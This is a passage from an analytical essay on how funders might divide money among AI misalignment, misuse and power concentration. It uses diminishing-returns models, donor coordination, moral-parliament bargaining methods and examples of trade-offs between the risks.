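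Karnofsky guessed that, in areas such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. That means 10^a = 2, so a is about 0.30 and the exponent 1/(1−a) is about 1.43. Raising 50, 30 and 20 to that power gives roughly 270, 130 and 73, so the shares are 57.1%, 27.5% and 15.4%. The table shows the best shares for other values of a.

| Shape of returns | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
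|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Power law, a = 0.2 | 54.2% | 28.6% | 17.2% |
| Power law, a = 0.30 (Karnofsky's guess) | 57.1% | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| Power law, a = 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Power law, a = 0.6 | 72.5% | 20.2% | 7.3% |
| Power law, a = 0.9 | 99.4% | 0.6% | less than 0.1% |
| Constant | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Returns are logarithmic in the limit as a approaches 0 and constant when a is 1. The more slowly returns diminish, the more money the area with the largest weight should get.

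If returns diminish as fast as Karnofsky guessed, the exact shares hardly matter as long as the funder doesn't put everything into one area. The best division produces about 296 units of good, the 50/30/20 split produces 295, and three equal shares produce 287, 3% less than the best. Putting everything into misalignment produces 200, about a third less than the best. If returns are close to constant, splitting the money does much less good than concentrating it.

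### Karnofsky's ten worldviews

Karnofsky's example has ten worldviews. A certain sum would do one unit of good under each of nine worldviews and five units under the best one. Giving that sum to each worldview does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good. Giving all ten sums to the best worldview does 5 × 2 = 10 units, because ten times the money does only twice as much good. The even split does more good until the best worldview is nine times as good as the others, when both approaches do 18 units.

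An uneven split does better than an even one, though. If the same power law holds at every level of spending, the best worldview should get 5^1.43 = 10 times as much as each of the others, or about 53% of the money. The total then rises to nearly 15.7 units. So the example supports giving something to all ten worldviews, but more than half the money to the best one.

In a footnote, Karnofsky allows for mistakes by supposing that one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing, and that nobody knows which. The even split then does at least 1,008 units of good, while backing the apparent favourite does about 208 on average, so spreading looks nearly five times as good.

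The benefit still comes from diminishing returns, though this may look like the investor's argument again. Every worldview now has a 10% chance of being the one worth 1,000 units, so the favourite has an expected value of 104 and each of the others about 101. The mistakes have nearly erased the favourite's lead. Putting ten times the money into one worldview does twice the good, while spreading it over all ten does almost ten times the good. If returns were constant, backing the favourite would still have a slightly higher expected value, 1,040 units compared with about 1,011 for spreading the money.

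### How quickly returns diminish

Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a theoretical argument for logarithmic returns in research. He considered a field with many separate problems whose difficulty varies by several orders of magnitude, and assumed that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable than easier ones.

Suppose a field has thirty equally valuable problems, of which ten cost $100,000 each to solve, ten cost $1 million each and ten cost $10 million each. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten solutions cost $1 million in total, the next ten cost $10 million and the last ten cost $100 million. Each batch does as much good as the one before but costs ten times as much, so the total good done grows roughly with the logarithm of spending.

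In practice, researchers don't know in advance how hard each problem is, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled the opposite extreme, where they divide resources equally among all the problems. In a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, doubling total investment from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4. Under logarithmic returns, the factor would have been 2. With 200 problems, which cover a wider range of difficulty, it was 1.9. So the logarithmic approximation is fairly accurate even when researchers can't tell which problems are easier, as long as the field has plenty of problems left.

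The logarithmic formula can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and it fails when one discovery is worth far more than all the others. It also can't be right for the very first dollars, because it makes their value infinite. So few people work on power concentration that the field may not yet have reached the range where the formula applies.

Cotton-Barratt (2015) found support for the theory in *Part 4* of the same series, using data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research. Studies of science funding also find diminishing returns. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) report them in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* studied successful researchers at a leading American institution and found that when a researcher's total funding rose by 1%, the number of publications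 rose by about 0.33%, while the publications' average quality fell by about 0.11%.

The 0.33 corresponds to *a* in the power law and is close to Karnofsky's 0.30. Adjusting for quality lowers the 0.33 to roughly 0.22. But these figures apply to giving one scientist more money. A funder can also hire more scientists, so returns across a field may diminish more slowly.

Estimates of a for AI safety are mostly guesses. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast philanthropists should spend to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. It assumes power-law returns, with a = 0.3 for research (90% range 0.1 to 0.6) and a = 0.2 for gaining influence over how AI develops (0.1 to 0.5). With weights of 50, 30 and 20, the range for research alone would move misalignment's best share from 52% to 72%. Cook, who chose the figures, reports spending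 as little as five minutes on some of them.

Their model also has an S-shaped curve linking preparation to the chance of success. The first efforts barely change the odds, later ones change them a lot, and the last ones make little difference. They started with $4 million, a thousandth of the $4 billion they assumed was available, and increased the money tenfold four times. The model's score for success rose by factors of about 1.4, 2.1, 3.4 and 2.1. The factor for the last step, from $4 billion to $40 billion, happens to match Karnofsky's guess, but no single value of a fits the whole curve.

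If returns to spending follow an S-shaped curve, splitting can be a mistake even for a large funder. Suppose each of the three areas needs $60 million before anything works. A funder who divides $100 million 50/30/20 achieves nothing, and would do better to put at least $60 million into a single area.

Economists have used other curves. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk, and that each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk. In his main scenario, half the risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He has so little evidence for the second figure that his simulations vary it from zero to 99%.

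Jones models AI risk as a whole, and applying his curve to three separate risks has the strange result that the best percentage split depends on the budget. Suppose, for illustration, that every $50 million spent in an area halves the removable risk there, and that the weights of 50, 30 and 20 measure how much removable risk each area starts with. The best split of $100 million is then about $68 million for misalignment, $31 million for misuse and less than $2 million for power concentration. With $1 billion, the shares are about 37%, 33% and 30%. Under logarithmic or power-law returns, the percentages would be the same at both budgets.

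Researchers have decent evidence that returns to research diminish, but very little about how quickly they diminish for any particular AI risk. This evidence supports splitting a large budget among several risks, but doesn't justify a share as precise as 27.5%.

### What other donors are spending

The analysis so far assumes a single funder. In reality, the good done by the next dollar in an area depends on how much everyone has already spent there, so the shares above describe the best division of the whole field's money. An individual donor should give to the areas that have received less than their share.

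Suppose, again with invented figures, that other donors already spend $90 million on misalignment, $8 million on misuse and $2 million on power concentration, and a new donor has $20 million to give. The field will then have $120 million in total. With logarithmic returns and weights of 50, 30 and 20, the ideal division is $60 million, $36 million and $24 million. Misalignment already has $30 million more than its ideal share, and the new donor can't take any of it back.

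The donor should therefore give nothing to misalignment and divide the $20 million so that total funding for misuse and power concentration is in the ratio 30 to 20. Misuse already has $8 million and power concentration has $2 million, so the total will be $30 million. That is $18 million for misuse and $12 million for power concentration, so the donor should give each $10 million.

| Area | Others' spending | New donor's gift | Total | Good done by the next dollar (w/x) |
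|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | $90 million | $0 | $90 million | 0.56 |
| Misuse | $8 million | $10 million | $18 million | 1.67 |
| Power concentration | $2 million | $10 million | $12 million | 1.67 |

Even after the gift, the next dollar would do three times as much good in either of the neglected areas as in misalignment. The donor would have to give $80 million before another dollar for misalignment would do as much good.

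A donor who ignored the others and divided the $20 million 50/30/20 would do 27% less good. A donor who gave it all to misalignment, because it is the best guess about which risk matters most, would do 83% less. Using Karnofsky's curve changes the best split only slightly, to nothing for misalignment, $11.2 million for misuse and $8.8 million for power concentration.

The donor also has to account for what other donors will give. If they are about to put another $40 million into misuse, the whole $20 million should go to power concentration instead. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, considered dipping into savings to donate more for a similar reason. Many Anthropic employees share his outlook on charity and might soon be rich, so he expected the causes he favours to have more money later, which meant his own donations would do more good if he gave them sooner.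 According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, his post started a wider discussion among effective altruists, people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

A division based on last year's totals could soon be badly out of date, because nobody knows how much of the new AI wealth will reach charities or when. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation held in July 2026, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic had perhaps $400 billion for philanthropy. He thought it wasn't crazy to expect them to spend 10% a year, and he predicted historically large increases in giving to AI safety. The political theorist Rob Reich replied that even wealthy people have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate,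 these donors would give $4 billion to $6 billion a year instead of $40 billion.

Other donors may also react. If they had planned to fund misuse work and the newcomer funds it first, they may move their money to misalignment, and the newcomer will in effect have funded more misalignment work. A donor who expects this needs to estimate how each gift will change the final totals, which is harder than looking up what others have spent.

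### Small donors and large ones

Most individual donors give too little to run into diminishing returns. In *Giving your all*, Landsburg (1997) argued that someone whose gift is small compared with the problem it addresses should give all of it to the worthiest cause. Landsburg contrasted this with investing, where buying Microsoft shares largely meets a portfolio's need for technology stocks, so it makes sense to buy something else next. A gift to fight cancer leaves the problem about as large as it was, so whatever made cancer the best cause for the first gift also makes it the best cause for the second.

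Landsburg offered a test for anyone planning to give to both CARE, an aid charity, and the American Cancer Society. Learning that a stranger had just given to CARE shouldn't change such a donor's decision to give to CARE first. The donor's own gift leaves CARE in the same position as the stranger's would, so it is no reason to switch to the Cancer Society either. Landsburg suspected that people who spread their gifts often do so because it feels good.

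*The one charity theorem* gives a mathematical argument for this. If the good done depends smoothly on how much each charity gets, then returns are almost constant over a small enough range of donations. A donor giving within that range should give everything to the charity where each extra dollar does the most good. Splitting is equally good only if two charities are exactly tied for best, which almost never happens.

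Figures in *Counterfactual Giving* show how small one donor's contribution can be. Americans gave $557 billion to charity in 2023. A lawyer on the median salary of $145,760 who donated all of it would have raised that total by less than a third of a millionth. The same gift to a well-known organisation would still increase its budget by less than a third of 1%.

The conclusion mostly holds for work on AI risk too, though the field is much smaller. In the invented example, power concentration has only $2 million, and the next dollar there does 20/2 = 10 units of good, compared with 30/8 = 3.75 in misuse. A donor who gives $10,000 to power concentration lowers the 10 to about 9.95. Lowering it to 3.75 would take more than $3.3 million, so anyone with less than that should give it all to power concentration. A donor with $20 million has more than enough to reach that point and should split the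 money.

This is why Karnofsky could recommend diversification for Open Philanthropy but advise against it for someone giving $100,000 a year. Coefficient Giving likewise thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on one area, and Snowden finds that the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply to large grantmaking institutions. Some projects also need a minimum sum, which is usually a further reason for a small donor to concentrate. If a charity needs $100,000 to hire a researcher and can't find another donor, half that sum may achieve nothing.

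Small donors can still put too much money into one area if they all reason the same way at once. Suppose 1,000 people with $20,000 each see the same figures. Each correctly concludes that power concentration is the best choice, and together they give it $20 million. The next dollar there would do only 0.91 units of good, while a dollar to misuse would still do 3.75. They would have done better by pooling their money and dividing it equally between the two areas, or even by each tossing a coin. Ozy, in the debate with Scott, thought that most people should give to only one charity but that the right one would differ from person to person. If donors disagree enough, their separate choices will spread the money even if nobody splits a gift.

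### Stakes, tractability and links between risks

A funder who divides money by credence alone assumes that the stakes are equal. The earlier Funder B had credences of 20/60/20, but its weights after allowing for stakes were 50/30/20. If returns are logarithmic, dividing the money by credence loses Funder B as much expected good as throwing away 22% of the budget.

Larger differences in stakes make splitting almost pointless. In Karnofsky's example, the less likely worldview has opportunities 1,000 times as good, which gives it a weight of 200 against 0.8 for the more likely worldview. Even with logarithmic returns, the less likely one should get 99.6% of the money.

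The funder also has to assume that money works equally well against each risk. Under logarithmic returns, an area's weight measures how much good it does to double spending there, which depends on tractability (how easy the problem is to reduce) as well as importance. If doubling the money for power concentration would remove twice as large a fraction of the risk as doubling it elsewhere, its weight should rise from 20 to 40, making the best shares about 42% for misalignment, 25% for misuse and 33% for power concentration. If half of the misalignment risk would remain whatever anyone spent, its weight should fall from 50 to 25, below the weight for misuse. Two funders who agree about the dangers could still choose very different budgets if they disagree about how much spending can reduce them.

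Finally, all these calculations add up the good done in each area as if the areas did not affect one another. That is reasonable if exactly one of the risks will prove decisive, as both invented funders assumed, but wrong if several catastrophes could happen. Suppose misalignment has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and misuse has an independent 10% chance. The chance of avoiding both is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. Eliminating the risk from misuse would raise that to 70%, a gain of seven percentage points. If misalignment were already solved, eliminating the risk from misuse would add ten points. Progress on one risk therefore makes work on the others more valuable, which favours a more even split. Work on one risk can also make another worse, which would favour a different split.

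The formula also fails for projects that help with several risks at once. Suppose a funder has divided the money perfectly, so that the next dollar would do one unit of good in each area. An information security project does half as much against each risk as a specialised project would. A dollar spent on it does 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 units of good, so the funder should choose it over any specialised project. But a manager of only one of the three budgets would count just half a unit of good per dollar and reject the project.

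## Moral parliaments: dividing money by bargaining or vote

An expected-value calculation needs one scale for comparing the three risks, and a funder can't always build one. Suppose three people agree on every probability. One thinks human extinction would be far worse than anything else AI could cause. Another cares most about the people an engineered pandemic would kill in the next decade. The third thinks a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as extinction. No discovery about AI would settle their dispute, and there may be no common unit for adding up their losses. A funder who finds all three views plausible faces the same problem.

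One approach to moral uncertainty is for the funder to imagine a moral parliament, in which delegates represent the rival worldviews in proportion to the funder's credence in each. The funder then divides the money the way the delegates would agree or vote to.

### Bostrom's proposal and proportional chances voting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006, developed it with Toby Ord, and published a short, informal version in 2009. He offered it as a metaphor that seemed roughly right rather than a finished theory. In his example, someone gives 10% credence to utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total happiness, and 90% to egoism, the view that they should look after themselves. The few utilitarian delegates can give way on most issues in return for support on the ones they think matter most. The person might then live selfishly but donate part of their income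 to research on threats to humanity's survival.

Ordinary majority voting would spoil this, because any bloc with more than half the delegates could ignore everyone else. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) recommend proportional chances voting, under which an option with 20% of the votes has a 20% chance of winning. Before the vote, delegates can propose new options and trade support. Even a large bloc has a reason to bargain with a small one, because the small bloc's preferred option might win.

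A lottery can also pick an option that hardly anyone supports. Newberry and Ord avoid this with a trick that Bostrom had already used. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins outright. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they never do.

Suppose the invented funder's parliament has 50 delegates for misalignment, 30 for misuse and 20 for power concentration, and each cares only about money spent on their own risk. These numbers now have to represent credence alone, because multiplying credence by stakes, as the earlier weights did, requires a common scale. Funder B's credences of 20%, 60% and 20% would give misuse a majority in its parliament.

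If the delegates make no deal, there is a 50% chance that misalignment gets the whole $100 million, a 30% chance that misuse does and a 20% chance that power concentration does. With constant returns, the misalignment delegates are equally happy with $50 million for certain or an even chance of $100 million, so they have no reason to negotiate a split. If the delegates vote instead of holding a lottery, misalignment gets everything.

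Diminishing returns give the delegates a reason to make a deal. On Karnofsky's curve, where ten times the money does twice the good, the misalignment delegates value a guaranteed $50 million about 62% more than a 50% chance of $100 million. The power-concentration delegates value a guaranteed $20 million about three times as much as a 20% chance of $100 million. All of them would prefer a 50/30/20 split to the lottery, but they would all prefer some other splits to it too, and the voting rule doesn't determine which one they choose.

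### Favourite theories, expected choiceworthiness and separate shares

Newberry and Ord use a restaurant order to show how a parliament differs from rival methods. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that also counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts the welfare of both, and 20% to an absolute rule against eating pork.

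If Kira follows her favourite theory, the one in which she has the most credence, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which is permissible under views with a combined credence of 50%. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, she would score each dish under each theory by the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it, then average the scores, weighted by credence. That probably favours the curry, because the other dishes are seriously wrong under the theories that rule them out, while the curry is only slightly worse under the human-centred view, because Kira would enjoy it a little less. Her parliament would probably choose the curry too, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

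A drawback of following a favourite theory is that the answer depends on how one counts theories. If the invented funder split the misalignment worldview into two versions with 25% credence each, misuse would become the favourite with 30%, though nothing about AI had changed. In a parliament, the delegates for both versions would vote the same way.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness requires an exchange rate between theories, and philosophers have no widely accepted way to set one. Some normalise the theories by stretching or shrinking each one's scores until every theory's scores are equally spread out across the options. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) point out in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that, even with an exchange rate, the method recommends a proportional split only by coincidence, for instance when returns diminish at exactly the right rate. This happens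 when returns are logarithmic and stakes are equal.

Kaczmarek and colleagues wanted to explain why splitting money by credence seems right to many people, and they mention Open Philanthropy as a funder that apparently does it. They imagine a marketplace instead of a parliament. Each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the money proportional to the funder's credence in that theory and can spend it alone or make deals with the others. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, had described an earlier version as internal bargaining, and Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, had drawn on the idea of ownership. If no deals are worthwhile, the invented funder's representatives spend $50 million, $30 million and $20 million on the risks their own theories prioritize.

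Some choices can't be divided, such as whom to hire as director. For these, each representative holds a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the funder's credence in that representative's worldview, and representatives can make deals before the draw. The three philosophers disagree about whether anyone should act on the result. One finds it plausible to randomise even over whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, while another finds that wildly unattractive. They therefore offer the alternative of choosing the option that had the best chance of winning.

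### Bargaining among three delegates

To predict what bargainers will agree on, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. A delegate's gain from a deal is its value to that delegate minus the value of the disagreement point. The formula raises each gain to the power of the delegate's credence and multiplies the results. For the invented funder, the delegates choose the deal that maximises

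(u₁ − d₁)^0.5 × (u₂ − d₂)^0.3 × (u₃ − d₃)^0.2

where u is the value of the deal to each delegate and d is the value of the disagreement point.

Nash's original version had no exponents, since it treated the bargainers as equals. He proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

- Measuring someone's values in different units makes no difference.
- No available alternative is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest.
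- Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that the bargainers wouldn't have chosen doesn't change what they choose.

Suppose each delegate gets one unit of value from every $1 million spent on their own risk and nothing from the rest. If the talks fail, no money is spent, so all three disagreement values are zero. A 50/30/20 split gives the largest possible product, about 35.7. Equal shares give 33.3, and any division that leaves one delegate with nothing gives zero.

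The logarithm of the product shows why the shares match the credences:

0.5 ln x₁ + 0.3 ln x₂ + 0.2 ln x₃

A funder with these weights would maximise the same sum if returns were logarithmic. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this holds generally, because Nash bargaining amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of each theory's gain. The delegates therefore agree to split the money in proportion to their weights even when returns are constant, whereas a funder maximising expected value would give it all to misalignment.

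They also agree on 50/30/20 if returns diminish according to a power law, as long as the exponent a is the same for every risk. The logarithm of x^a is a times the logarithm of x, so a shared exponent multiplies every term by the same number and leaves the best shares unchanged. If the exponents differ, each share is proportional to credence times a. If a is 0.2 for misalignment and 0.3 for the other two risks, the split is 40/36/24.

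Nash bargaining doesn't require an exchange rate between the delegates' values. If the misuse delegate claims that every benefit is worth 1,000 times as much, the products for all possible deals rise by the same factor, so the best deal stays the same. In Karnofsky's example, a worldview with 20% credence offers opportunities 1,000 times as good, so maximizing expected value gives it nearly all the money. Nash bargaining from a disagreement point of zero would give it 20%.

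### A project that every delegate partly values

Suppose the delegates can also fund a shared project, such as information security, and each values a dollar spent on it at 0.7 of a dollar spent on their own risk. If the whole $100 million goes to security, each delegate gets 70 units of value, compared with 50, 30 and 20 under the 50/30/20 split. This is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one worldview better off by its own standards and none worse off. The Nash product rises from 35.7 to its maximum of 70, so Nash bargaining gives security all the money.

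In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version with two theories, a compromise worth 0.7 to each theory beats every other option as long as both have a credence between 30% and 70%. With three delegates, security likewise gets everything unless one delegate has more than 70% of the credence.

To get this result, the managers have to make a deal in which each agrees to fund security if the others do. With separate budgets but no deal, a manager who counts only one risk would still decline to fund it.

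The methods differ more when the shared project is less attractive, as in the table's case where each delegate values security at only 0.4 per dollar. To apply expected choiceworthiness, the table assumes that all three delegates place the same value on a dollar spent on their own risk. All figures are invented, rounded, and in millions of dollars.

| Method | No shared project | Security worth 0.7 | Security worth 0.4 |
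|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Misalignment 100 | Misalignment 100 | Misalignment 100 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Misalignment 100 | Security 100 | Misalignment 100 |
| Separate shares without deals | 50/30/20 | 50/30/20 | 50/30/20 |
| Separate shares with deals | 50/30/20 | Security 100 | Security 66.7, misalignment 26.7, misuse 6.7 |
| Weighted Nash bargaining from zero | 50/30/20 | Security 100 | Security 83.3, misalignment 16.7 |

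The row for separate shares with deals follows Kaczmarek and colleagues, who use Nash's original formula without exponents because credence has already determined how much each representative owns. In the last column, this gives the misalignment representative about 53 units of value, slightly more than the 50 available without a deal. Weighted bargaining from zero gives that representative exactly 50, so all the benefit of cooperating goes to the other two. The results differ because the first method assumes that each representative keeps its own share if the talks fail, while the second assumes that they all get nothing.

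### What happens if the talks fail

Suppose two delegates with equal credence are dividing $100 million between misalignment and misuse, and each cares only about their own risk. If none of the money is spent unless they agree, they settle on an even split. If last year's budget of $80 million for misalignment and $20 million for misuse is repeated unless they agree, they keep that split, because the misalignment delegate will veto anything below $80 million and the misuse delegate has nothing to offer in exchange.

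The delegates' equal credences affect only new money. If the budget grows to $120 million and last year's grants are still guaranteed, the delegates split the extra $20 million equally and end up with $90 million and $30 million. A funder who takes the current budget as the disagreement point will therefore protect existing programmes, however little credence supports them. Karnofsky's fairness agreements avoid this because they are based on an imagined deal made before anyone knew how things would turn out.

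Between real negotiators, what happens without a deal is a matter of fact. Imaginary delegates never walk out, so somebody has to choose the disagreement point for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three main candidates:

- Each theory gets the worst result it could get from any available option.
- A lottery weighted by credence picks one theory, which then decides everything.
- Something outside the bargain happens, such as the funder doing nothing.

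With three delegates who care only about their own risks, all three candidates lead to a 50/30/20 split if returns are constant. In other cases the results can differ, and the worst-result version has a peculiar flaw. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grantmaker torn between counting all sentient animals and counting only humans. The table gives the value of four applications under each view.

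| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Including the rat experiments can change the decision, even though the cash is better under both views and nobody would choose the experiments. Suppose the grantmaker's credences are equal. Without the rat application, the worst results for the two views are 10 and 0, and Nash bargaining selects disease eradication. With it, the worst result for the view that counts all animals falls to −50. That view would now do much worse if the talks failed, which weakens its bargaining position, and the money goes to the cash programme instead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest looking for the worst result only among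 options that no alternative beats under every view.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use the proportional split as the disagreement point, because each representative owns a share and can always spend it alone. This guarantees that every worldview does at least as well as it would without bargaining. But the theory assumes that credence should determine who owns the money, so it can't serve as independent evidence for dividing the money in proportion to credence.

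### Objections and replies

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. They softened this conclusion in the version published in 2024. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote them there as finding bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

They worry that the result depends on how many decisions the delegates consider at once. In one example, Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving $1 million to work on extinction risk and giving it to local homeless people. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian view, on which the donation matters much more, and a common-sense view, on which not killing matters much more. If the delegates take both questions together, each gives way on the one that matters less to them. Jenny then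 lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, which scores 9 under both views on a scale from −10 to 10. If the delegates take the questions separately, they have nothing to trade, so Jenny tosses a coin for each and averages zero under both views.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the delegates should consider all the plans a person can decide on now. Nobody can settle all their future choices at once, but Jenny can easily settle these two together. By the same reasoning, a foundation's delegates should bargain over the annual budget rather than meet again for each grant. The reply is incomplete because Kaczmarek and colleagues don't fully explain what it means to be able to decide on something.

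Another objection is that, with constant returns, a 50/30/20 split scores no higher under Nash's formula than a single lottery for the whole budget with the same odds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin. They suspect that such people either expect diminishing returns or are wrong to want a split. Diminishing returns do favour the split, as they did under proportional chances voting. Kaczmarek and colleagues also note that one version of their theory doesn't randomise.

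Voting can also produce cycles. Suppose three equal groups of delegates rank options A, B and C as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If a parliament takes such choices one at a time, it can make a series of decisions that every delegate likes less than some other series. Newberry and Ord note that the problem shrinks as delegates consider more decisions together, and would disappear if they considered everything at once. But such a parliament would be too complicated to give practical guidance.

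Newberry and Ord think it is nearly impossible to avoid fanaticism, in which a tiny credence in enormous stakes determines every decision, without this inconsistency. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate fanaticism with a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. She learns that about 10 quintillion insects are alive at any time, and devotes nearly all her time and money to their suffering just in case. Bargaining makes fanaticism less likely, since delegates gain no influence by claiming higher stakes. But a theory with 1% of the credence can still win if the disagreement point barely affects it and is terrible for the theory with the other 99%.

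The same protection is a weakness when the stakes really do differ and the difference can be measured. Delegates can still concede minor issues to win major ones, as Jenny's did. But three delegates who each care only about their own risk will settle at 50/30/20 even if the funder has good reason to think one catastrophe would be ten times as bad as another. Parliaments suit a funder who thinks no such comparison is possible.

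Newberry and Ord also concede that the model is underspecified. Real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and finding the ideal rules for an imaginary one might be as hard as finding the ideal form of government.

### The Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a web tool in which users choose worldviews, projects and a method for dividing the money, so they can compare methods on the same problem. A worldview is a set of numbers from 0 to 1 for how much various things matter, covering five topics: which creatures count, whether future people count as much as present ones, whether preventing harm matters more than creating benefits, what makes a life or a society good, and how much risk is acceptable. In the Kantian worldview, for instance, humans get full weight and animals none, justice matters rather than pleasure, and risk is to be avoided.

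The original version of the tool has 19 hypothetical projects. Each has a scale (how much good it would do if it succeeded and all its effects were valued) and chances of success, failure and backfiring. The tool also records who or what benefits. It combines this information with a worldview's weights to score the project, so a shrimp welfare project can score very highly under a worldview that values invertebrates and zero under one that doesn't.

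Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey to build a rough parliament for the effective altruism community, with utilitarians of various kinds holding two-thirds of the seats. The delegates considered three projects in global health and development, three in animal welfare and three aimed at global catastrophes, including one on AI. The seats and projects stayed the same, but the results varied greatly with the method:

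- Following the favourite theory strongly favoured the projects on global catastrophes.
- Maximising expected choiceworthiness divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI.
- Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare.
- Approval voting, in which delegates back every allocation they find acceptable, spread money across all three cause areas but gave little to standard global health projects.
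- Nash bargaining and the moral marketplace gave similar results to each other and spread the money most widely.

The results also depended on factual assumptions. The Cassandra Fund, one of the projects, raises public awareness of threats to humanity's survival to get safety laws passed. With every worldview equally represented, it did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. Increasing its assumed scale tenfold made it a favourite under the first two methods but not under approval voting. The team spent many hours discussing the numbers and found it hard to agree on them. The team also warns that some worldviews may not fit the format, since many people who believe in strict moral rules think about whether an act is permissible rather than how much value it has.

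Rethink Priorities later let users add new worldviews and projects to the tool through a spreadsheet. It also published ready-made parliaments for healthcare, global health charities, farmed animals and the growth of effective altruism. *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, describes the healthcare version, which offers eight methods and lets users add diminishing returns. In a Covid-19 example, delegates who prioritised rescuing people in immediate danger scored antiviral drugs for hospitals highest. Libertarian delegates preferred a voluntary vaccination campaign and strongly opposed enforcing mask rules.

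### A parliament for the three AI risks

Nobody appears to have published a moral parliament that divides money among misalignment, misuse and power concentration. The example of three delegates with 50%, 30% and 20% of the credence extends the general models. AI was a single project in the effective altruism parliament.

The closest published case is Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources*, which concerns strategy more than morality. One of its four worldviews, "AI Elites", favours a small, highly committed movement that works mainly on AI safety and is willing to take risks. The others favour a mass movement, a committed group working on many causes, or an appeal to mainstream donors. Its five projects include AI safety videos and fellowships for people moving into the field. Rethink Priorities offers the model as a template and doesn't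 endorse its results, because there is no reliable data on how well such projects work.

A funder could use the customisable tool to build a parliament for AI risks. It could easily include some disagreements about values, such as how bad a lasting dictatorship would be compared with extinction, or how much weight to give future generations. Factual disagreements would be harder to include. In the healthcare version, participants supply the values and experts estimate what each project would achieve. Clatterbuck and colleagues separate the two so that participants' factual mistakes don't distort the allocation.

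Experts disagree about the facts of AI risk, and those disagreements explain much of why some people prioritize misalignment and others misuse. If the funder enters a single set of estimates, the delegates will never consider much of the dispute. If each delegate brings their own estimates, they may end up bargaining over questions that evidence should settle, such as whether AI can help a novice start a pandemic.

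## When work on one risk makes another worse

Dividing a budget works best when a grant for one risk doesn't worsen the others. Suppose a dollar spent campaigning to restrict access to powerful models prevents one unit of harm from misuse but causes 0.8 units by concentrating power. The net gain across all three risks is 0.2 units, but a manager who counts only misuse will rate the campaign as highly as a project that prevents the same amount of misuse with no side effects.

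Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that taking time to build AI safely could let authoritarian states get ahead. He adds that democracies may need powerful AI tools against those states, but their own governments could turn the same tools on their citizens. He also writes that an overreaction to AI-assisted bioterrorism could lead to a surveillance state.

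Some of these conflicts involve decisions that can't be split in proportion to credence. A company either publishes a model or keeps it private, and a government either merges the leading AI projects or leaves them separate.

### Releasing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. If the developer lets everyone download them, the model is called open-weight.

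A public dispute over open-weight models arose in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, led Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies to sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

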